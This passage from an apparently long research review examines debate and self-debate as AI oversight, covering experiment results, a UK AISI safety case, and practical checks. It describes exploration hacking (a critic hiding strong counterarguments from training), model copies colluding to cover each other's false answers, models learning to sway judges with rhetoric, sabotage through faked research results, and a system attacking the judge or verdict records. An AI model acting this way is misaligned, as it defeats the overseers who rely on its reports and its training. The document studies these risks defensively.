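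| Model and questions | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, debate | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.0% | 58.8% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 48.3% | 20.7% | 55.2% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 41.0% | 39.3% | 46.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 66.7% | 60.7% | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 65.3% | 62.0% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
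| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 47.7% | 45.0% | 64.0% | 79.6% |

Accuracy was lower after debate in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Qwen and Llama agreed more after reading each other's responses, but they did not become more accurate. Debate also used more than twice as many tokens.

In another condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen did better on the mathematics questions with this unrelated reasoning (63.2%) than with its copies' reasoning about the actual problem (58.8%). The unrelated reasoning may have contained useful examples of arithmetic, but the result is no evidence that the copies helped one another.

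Individual copies changed more than the martingale model would suggest. On mathematics, Ministral abandoned 70.0% of its right answers after reading the other copies and corrected 10.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen abandoned 6.9% and corrected 18.8%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that if a copy corrects a constant share c of its wrong answers in each round and abandons a constant share a of its right ones, its accuracy moves toward c / (c + a). At the rates above, that is about 73% for Qwen and 13% for Ministral.

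Ministral's collapse may partly be an artefact of the limit on answer length. The researchers limited answers on the mathematics questions to 350 tokens, and they had to raise the limit for MMLU because Ministral in particular kept breaking the required format.

The vote also discarded correct answers. After debate on MMLU, at least one of the ten Llama copies had the right answer to 69.3% of the questions, but the vote chose it for only 45.0%. A judge who examined the reasons could in principle side with the minority, but these experiments do not test that advantage of judged debate.

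Agreement after a discussion is also weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between copies that worked separately. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B discuss 250 difficult multiple-choice questions, all five ended on the same wrong answer 16.4% of the time. Five copies that answered independently did so 2.4% of the time.

### Mixed groups disagree more without changing their answers

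If copies agree too readily, different models might challenge one another more. Qian tested this with 50 opinion questions from international surveys. One group had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and another had three different GPT-5.6 models. A mixed group had GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. Before each reply, Qian gave the model a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. With each reply, the model recorded how much it agreed with the message it was answering and its current answer to the original question, which the other members could not see.

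In two-member debates with hostile instructions, copies of the same model leaned toward disagreement in 12.0% of replies, different models from the same family in 23.0%, and models from different families in 43.7%. With neutral instructions, copies strongly agreed with 87.3% of the messages they answered, and mixed pairs with 66.7%. A judge model that saw only the text mostly confirmed these agreement and disagreement labels.

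But the mixed group's members were no more likely to change their choices. In every group, members ended the debate with their initial choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In another test with the mixed pairs, Qian secretly instructed one member to oppose the other's central conclusion. The other member changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

Some of this stability may come from pairs that agreed from the start. In one example, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both rejected the idea that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons and Inkling conceded both points, but neither model had reason to change its choice. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether more revision would have been better.

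The extra disagreement could still be useful in judged debate. The format requires debaters to keep to their positions, and a judge may learn from an objection even if it doesn't persuade the opponent. Questions with known answers make it easier to test whether a different model raises better objections or just more of them.

### Mixed teams on questions with known answers

Zhang and colleagues changed four of the consensus methods so that each agent response came from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. The table gives average accuracy over the nine benchmarks. Society of Minds is the original method of Du and colleagues.

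| Method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

Compared with the better of the two single-model teams, mixed teams scored about 2 points higher with two of the methods, barely higher with ChatEval, and 1.7 points lower with AgentVerse. The researchers emphasise that mixed teams always beat the average of the two single-model teams, but a developer with access to both models would compare the mixed team with the better one. AgentVerse is also the only one of the four methods in which a judging agent picks the final answer, although its agents do not argue for opposite sides. The best mixed team did no better than a single copy of GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step, which averaged 77.0% across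 the nine benchmarks by our calculation.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the questions by which of the two models could answer them when teamed only with copies of itself. The mixed team gained mostly on questions that only one model got right. When both models were wrong, the mixed team was usually wrong too.

In *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured what determines the size of the gain. For nine combinations of models and mathematics benchmarks, they replaced one of three copies with a different model and compared the two remaining copies with copies in an unmixed team. After one exchange, the remaining copies gained an average of 9.6 points in the six combinations where the replacement was better at the task, and 0.5 points in the three where it was worse.

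The gain was roughly proportional to the product of two quantities:

gain ≈ constant × newcomer's advantage × reception

The advantage is how much more accurate the newcomer is than the copies, or zero if it is less accurate. Reception is how often a copy with a wrong answer corrects it when the newcomer has the right one. Part of this relationship holds almost by definition, because if the newcomer can solve nearly everything the copies can, its advantage is the share of questions on which it can help them.

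A more demanding test kept two copies of Qwen2.5-7B and changed the model that joined them. Gemma 3 12B, which was 9.1 points more accurate than Qwen, raised the copies' accuracy by 7.9 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points more accurate than Qwen, the researchers used the earlier results and the reception rate measured with Gemma to predict a gain of 15.1 points. The actual gain was 16.9 points.

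Adding a weaker model to a debate can still supply correct answers, but it also spreads wrong ones. When Qwen2.5-7B joined two copies of Gemma on questions that require combining several facts, the share of wrong answers the copies corrected rose by 9.7 points, and the share of right answers they abandoned rose by 9.3 points. The net gain was 1.2 points.

In the five teams that the researchers examined most closely, the majority's best accuracy never exceeded the newcomer's best accuracy within the team. But the newcomer was also reading the others' answers, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.7% when it joined two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A fairer comparison is with a team of three copies of Gemini, the stronger model. That team's members reached 81.6% at best, while majorities in the two mixed teams of Gemini and GPT-4.1 reached 82.5% and 82.7%. This gain of about one point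 is the clearest sign in these results that two models of similar strength can do better together.

The gain also takes much more computation. When the newcomer was the stronger model, a five-round debate used between 41 and 87 times as many tokens as a single call to that model. The debate was more accurate in only three of nine cases, even when the researchers picked its best round afterwards. The extra computation matters less in scalable oversight, because a developer cannot simply trust the strongest model's answer. But when the proposer is the strongest model, a stronger critic may not be available.

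### What can go wrong with unequal debaters

When two different models debate, the judge may side with the more skilled debater even if the other has the right answer. Suppose that arguing for the right answer is worth 150 points on the Elo scale from the moral debates. Between two copies of one model, the right side would then win about 70% of the time. In the moral debates, o3 was rated 199 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash. If those two models debated, the right side would win 88% of the time when o3 defended it but only 43% when Gemini did. The average would be about 66%, slightly lower than with two copies.

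A developer could run each debate twice with the sides swapped, but only if the answers are assigned. If the proposer chooses its own answer and a weaker model has to criticise it, the sides can't be swapped fairly.

Nilayam and colleagues also instructed newcomers to defend a plausible wrong answer. The two copies of Qwen ended 21.4 points above copies in an unmixed team when GPT-OSS-120B joined them and argued honestly, but 6.2 points below when it argued for wrong answers. The wrong-answer setup is closer to a judged debate, in which one side often has to defend a falsehood, although Qwen could give in and no judge checked the reasons.

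In "Who Flips?", arguments from other models were on average no more persuasive than a model's own. An outside critic also brought no clear benefit in the DeepMind training runs, although that critic did not learn during training.

Two studies, one by Kim, Garg and colleagues and one by Goel and colleagues, found that models from different makers also share many mistakes. This is probably in part because they learn from much of the same text. Reducing the overlap may not help much. In an exploratory test with 250 questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B in a group that voted on answers. The correlation between the members' successes and failures fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of the vote rose by only 0.3 points.

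Using two different models can remove an advantage of self-debate because, if Irving is right, a different model may be worse than a copy at catching what the proposer deliberately hides.

### Ways to make copies differ

A developer could instead keep one model and vary what its copies do or see. The easiest way is to vary their instructions. Nilayam and colleagues told one copy of Gemma 3 12B to be careful, another to be critical and a third to be concise, and varied how randomly they chose their words. Before discussion, at least one copy had the right answer on 70.0% of problems, compared with 67.8% for copies with identical settings. But after discussion, the majority of the varied copies chose the right answer on at most 63.7% of problems, compared with 67.9% for the identical copies.

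Choi and colleagues assigned professional roles to copies of Qwen2.5-7B. On medical questions, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" reached 84.2% accuracy with the best form of discussion and 82.4% with an immediate vote. On school mathematics, a similar mix of roles did worse with discussion (89.0%) than with a vote (93.7%).

Neither method gives the copies any new information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all agents have the same evidence, an ideal reader who has seen that evidence learns nothing more about the answer from their messages. Like Young's theorem, this result leaves out the help a real, imperfect reader might get from an objection. But it gives a reason to show the copies different evidence.

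Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five copies of Llama 3.1 8B choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Each copy also saw two of six further criteria, which favoured the right one. A single copy that saw all ten criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five copies chose correctly only 18.2% of the time after debating, worse than guessing, and 7.7% of the time with a simple vote.

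The copies failed mainly because they did not share what they knew. Every copy mentioned all of its private criteria in only 6% of cases. In the first round, 78.7% of the answers named the wrong candidate. A copy that had named that candidate abandoned it only 4.4% of the time when its four partners had all named it too. That figure rose to 63% when the researcher replaced the partners' messages with text about other cases. A larger model might well share evidence better, so the findings apply more to small models in consensus debates than to split evidence in general.

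A judged debate would give each side a stronger reason to reveal documents that help its case, but also a reason to withhold the others. If only the proposer has read a damaging document, the critic cannot bring it up. In the experiments with hidden stories, both copies read the whole text, so either could expose what the other left out. A developer might therefore give both copies the same core documents and let the critic search for more.

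Tools could help with mistakes that copies share. If both copies misread the same number in a long list, a critic that can add up the list with a program would still find the correct total. Qian suggests giving members different information, environments or tools, but leaves a direct test to future work. In an exploratory test with 80 Python problems, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the information between copies and added an outside check. Debate did 8.7 points better than a control with irrelevant messages, but the uncertainty range ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 18.8.

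Fine-tuning a copy, or training it further on selected examples, would change its weights without necessarily making it much stronger or weaker than its opponent. A developer could train the critic on the proposer's past mistakes that people or tools have caught, and the critic might learn to recognise similar mistakes in new answers. But it would have no examples of the mistakes nobody has caught, which are the ones two copies are most likely to share.

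## What must hold before self-debate can be relied on as oversight?

An experiment in which self-debate raised accuracy is not enough to justify relying on it as oversight. In 2025, UK AISI sketched a safety case that sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this sketch, an AI company uses a model slightly more capable than people to do AI research, and the model might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The company trains the model through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

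The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays the game well is mostly honest.
3. It stays honest during use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

UK AISI defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake that both copies make counts as a failure, even if the debate shows the judge what the model believes. UK AISI's sketch treats both debaters as parts of one system under training, so most of its gaps are also gaps in the case for self-debate. UK AISI thinks nobody could make the sketch's argument convincingly with current techniques.

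### Has the model learned to play well?

The first claim is that training has come close to an equilibrium in which neither player could gain much by changing how it plays. A developer can watch the rewards level off, but this only shows that small changes no longer help, and the players may still be stuck in mediocre play. UK AISI has only weak evidence that training would find the right equilibrium, which comes from a mathematical result about much simpler games.

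Having one model argue both sides helps this claim hold. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving explained that a Go program trained against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a strong player. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player. But the judge usually stays the same, so the model can still learn tricks that work only on the judge, as the critic did in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

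Irving also said that current models lose accuracy after only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, while people can argue for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Good results with a single critique are therefore little evidence about the long debates the theory describes.

### Exploration guarantees

UK AISI's main worry about training is exploration hacking. A model might avoid some high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. For example, a critic might never use some good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so the rewards would level off just as if the model had no improvements left to find.

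An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model is not passing up much reward in this way. To get one, a developer would need to estimate how much reward the model is missing, but would not have to define scheming or look for it directly. UK AISI does not know how to make this estimate reliably and calls that a major gap. Its suggestions include training a second model to predict how much reward further exploration would earn, and sampling many attempts from a trusted model to see how much reward a larger search finds. It expects researchers will also need new ways to examine a model's internal workings.

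One of its suggestions, which is fairly easy to try, is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's share of the judge's votes only falls from 70% to 68%, the critic probably had few strong objections left to discover. If it falls to 45%, either the critic had been missing good objections or it has learned to exploit the judge. Questions with known answers can separate these two cases, because a critic that has found real flaws should gain votes mainly against wrong solutions.

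In a self-debate, the developer has to copy the weights before running this test, or training the critic would change the proposer too. A small drop is limited evidence, since a critic that holds back on purpose might keep doing so during the extra training.

### Would copies cover for each other?

If training has accidentally given a model an aim that its developer would not approve of, both copies will have that aim and might not challenge each other's false answers. Two different models could also share an aim, but for copies this is the natural assumption. UK AISI has a related concern that separate runs of one system might coordinate because they share an underlying model. It also considers that a judge model could side with the model it is judging.

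The usual reply is that debate rewards each side for working against the other, since the critic gains whatever the proposer loses. This incentive remained in the DeepMind runs, even though a single model earns the same total reward whichever copy wins. The algorithm compared critiques only with one another, so it reinforced those that exposed the proposer.

The reply works only if the model sometimes makes the damaging objection and the judge recognises it. Training can make such critiques more common even if they start at one in a thousand, but it has nothing to reinforce if they never occur. A copy that gives up reward to protect a shared aim is not yet playing as the theory assumes, so the developer cannot cite the rewards alone as proof that the copies are not colluding. An exploration guarantee would fill this gap by establishing that no untried critique would win many more votes. The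 copies could then not be hiding much that the judge would have recognised.

A copy of the proposer may have access to more of what the proposer withholds, as Irving expects, but it may also be more likely to withhold the same information. It is therefore hard to say whether a copy or a different model makes the safer critic.

### Does good play lead to correct answers?

UK AISI argues for the second claim by comparing debate with an imaginary process, too large to run in practice, that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge to rule on every branch. The developer has to show that a real debate, which follows a single branch, gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process would usually be right.

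Shared errors weaken the comparison, because if both copies overlook an objection, their debate will leave out a branch that the exhaustive process would include. Obfuscated arguments weaken it too, since neither debater can find the flaw. In a 2025 paper, UK AISI hoped that prover-estimator debate, a then unpublished protocol, would solve that problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published it, but Irving, who worked on both papers, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that there is still no good solution. He thinks the same problem could affect any method in which models help to supervise themselves, so a developer could not avoid it by replacing debate with self-critique.

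The exhaustive process could also reach the wrong answer. Suppose a proposer argues that a program is safe, using "safe" in one step to mean that it passed its tests and in another to mean that it can't cause harm. A judge who sees one step at a time could accept both. Cross-examination lets an opponent expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not penalise it. Some true claims may also be impossible to defend step by step, particularly in AI research, where experienced researchers often rely on a sense of which ideas are promising. Using the same model on both sides does not obviously affect either problem.

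### Judges who can be swayed

The second claim also depends on the judge. The judge's random errors should average out over training, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones. In practice, the judge during training would be a model that imitates people, so the developer has to show both that people judge well enough and that the model imitates them faithfully. UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

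*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily rhetoric can sway people. Language models debated who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the original story had suspected. Both sides could use any fact in the story but could not invent facts. The human judges had not read the story and earned a bonus if they identified the culprit.

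The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some versions gave more weight to information the judge had learned early on, some were longer, some used professional-sounding jargon, and some contained logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options. Each technique appeared equally often on the right and wrong sides. Including the four originals, there were 68 debates, and each of the 369 participants judged one.

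The rhetoric moved verdicts toward the side using it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If people would otherwise split evenly, about 59% would choose a suspect when that suspect's accuser used these techniques, and about 41% would when the opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the study can't show which of them work.

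The effect could be smaller in a real debate. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent had no chance to point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon. They also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and moved none away, which makes 8.6 points a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary rhetoric. It is more realistic as a picture of training, because training also selects whatever moves the judge, and does so far more thoroughly than a filter using six judges.

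In a self-debate, both copies have the same rhetorical skills, so their efforts might partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues did not test this because they manipulated only one side at a time. The sides also often have different roles, and a critic who speaks last may have more use for rhetorical techniques than a proposer who must write first.

Warning the judge is probably not enough. In the 2026 training runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the judge model to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the proposer might cite results that do not exist. The proposer still learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers.

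Using several judges can help if their weaknesses differ. Suppose seven judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right 71% of the time. If a piece of rhetoric lowers every judge's accuracy to 45%, the majority will be right only 39% of the time, which is worse than any single judge. But if it lowers the accuracy of only three judges to 45%, the majority will still be right 58% of the time.

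This is an argument for varied juries, and the experiments with mixed panels of AI judges give it some support. However, if the jury's verdict serves as the reward, training may eventually find something that sways all its members. In Zhou's experiment, the problem got worse when a panel of three model families supplied the reward.

### Will the model stay honest in use?

A model that answers honestly in training may behave differently on new kinds of questions. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example from Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind model. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

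For the third claim, UK AISI relies on continued training. The developer would put every answer and action up for debate and update the model at regular intervals, using the same rewards as before. Self-debate makes this easier to organise because the critic is always available and improves with the proposer, whereas a developer using two different models would have to keep both up to date. But a new kind of question is new to both copies, and if both misunderstand it in the same way, the debates will not reveal that the error rate has risen.

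Continued training also corrects mistakes only after they happen, so the fourth claim is that a few mistakes can do only limited damage. In the sketch, one copy of the model answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another does one or two weeks of human work in perhaps 12 hours, inside a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre.

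UK AISI suggests a bound on the total harm over T decisions, compared with those of a fully aligned system. It grows roughly in proportion to

ρk√T + ρεT

Here, ρ is the most harm that a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions between updates, and ε is the error rate that remains after training. The first part is the harm from correcting the model late. If the model makes four times as many decisions, the first part doubles and the second quadruples. Shared errors belong in the second part, because more debates between copies that make the same mistake don't reduce ε.

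It also matters how errors cluster. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in each run, 1% of them are bad, and it would take 30 bad actions to sabotage a paper. If the errors are independent, a run contains ten bad actions on average, and fewer than one run in a million contains 30. Now suppose the model gets everything about one topic wrong, makes no other mistakes, and works on that topic in one run in a hundred. The error rate is still 1%, but all 1,000 actions in that run are bad, which is enough to sabotage the paper. UK AISI assumes that each error has the worst possible effect, so a developer would need to know how errors are distributed as well as how common they are.

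The company would also debate each finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate independently, it would pass five in a row about 0.03% of the time. But if it passes because both copies believe the false result, it could easily pass all five.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving discussed these prospects at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky said he expects aligning superintelligent systems to be beyond current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, *Transcript*, 2026).

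Irving disagrees, but he told 80,000 Hours that no method now in use definitely works at scale and that AI companies should already have slowed down. He thinks the companies' mixture of training, self-supervision and monitoring could work, but knows of no strong argument that it will. He hopes that a model which starts close enough to good behaviour will supervise its own further training well and so move closer still. He also accepts that a training method may have no good outcome to move toward, in which case more training would only make things worse. His new organisation, Resolution, aims to use mathematical models and small experiments to find out in advance which methods fail.

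A system that plans well enough to do valuable research, and that is trying to win a debate, might look for ways to win outside the rules, such as attacking the judge or the computers that record the verdict. Giving the two sides opposite rewards would not prevent this, because those rewards are what make winning valuable. Defenders of debate can reply that people try hard to win arguments without considering every possible means, and that a trained model may do the same, but nobody has shown that it would.

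UK AISI avoids part of this dispute by assuming the model is not extremely superhuman and keeping it offline. Debate might therefore be useful for supervising an AI researcher that is slightly better than human researchers, even if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence. UK AISI hopes such a system could help solve the harder problem. That plan still depends on recognising when a model has become too capable for the assumption to hold.

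### Checks that a developer can run

Nobody can yet complete the safety case, but a developer can test a particular self-debate for some of the known weaknesses. The test requires questions that have known answers and resemble the ones the developer wants to use debate for. It should include enough questions that the model gets wrong when it has no assigned side.

One check is to run each debate twice, swapping which answer each speaker defends. Suppose the judge picks the same answer both times on 80 questions out of 100, and on the other 20 picks whichever answer the second speaker defends. The developer should treat those 20 as undecided, because the verdicts depend on the speaking order. The other 80 verdicts may still be wrong, because swapping sides doesn't correct an error that both copies share. If the proposer chooses its own answer, the developer can instead vary which side speaks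 last.

The developer should also compare debate with open consultancy and with a judge who sees only the solution. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate exposed more of the model's wrong answers but did worse on its right ones, and overall accuracy can be misleading when this happens. Suppose debate catches 20 percentage points more of the wrong answers and rejects 3 points more of the right ones. Debate then improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong on more than about 13% of questions. If the model is wrong less often than that, debate lowers overall accuracy while still catching more mistakes, and the developer has to decide whether missing a mistake is worse than rejecting a correct answer.

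The developer can compare the critic with the judge by giving each the same solutions separately and asking which are correct. The critic should do better, as it did in the successful debates of Elasky and colleagues. The judge must also be able to check the critic's objections. The developer can test this by adding false objections to correct solutions and counting how often the judge accepts them. The developer needs to repeat both tests after training, because a critic that learned to attack every solution may still recognise correct ones when asked directly.

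Finally, the developer can test whether a critic from another model family catches wrong solutions that the original critic approved. The original model would also catch some of these errors on a second try, so the fair comparison is with a fresh copy of it. Suppose the original critic approved 80 wrong solutions. A fresh copy catches 20 of them, and a critic from another family, about as good at the task overall, catches 35. The difference suggests that copies share some errors that a different model can find, and that a second model may be worth paying for. If the other critic catches only 21, it adds little beyond a second try. Both families may share the remaining errors, and to find those the developer needs evidence that neither model supplied, such as a calculation or an experiment.
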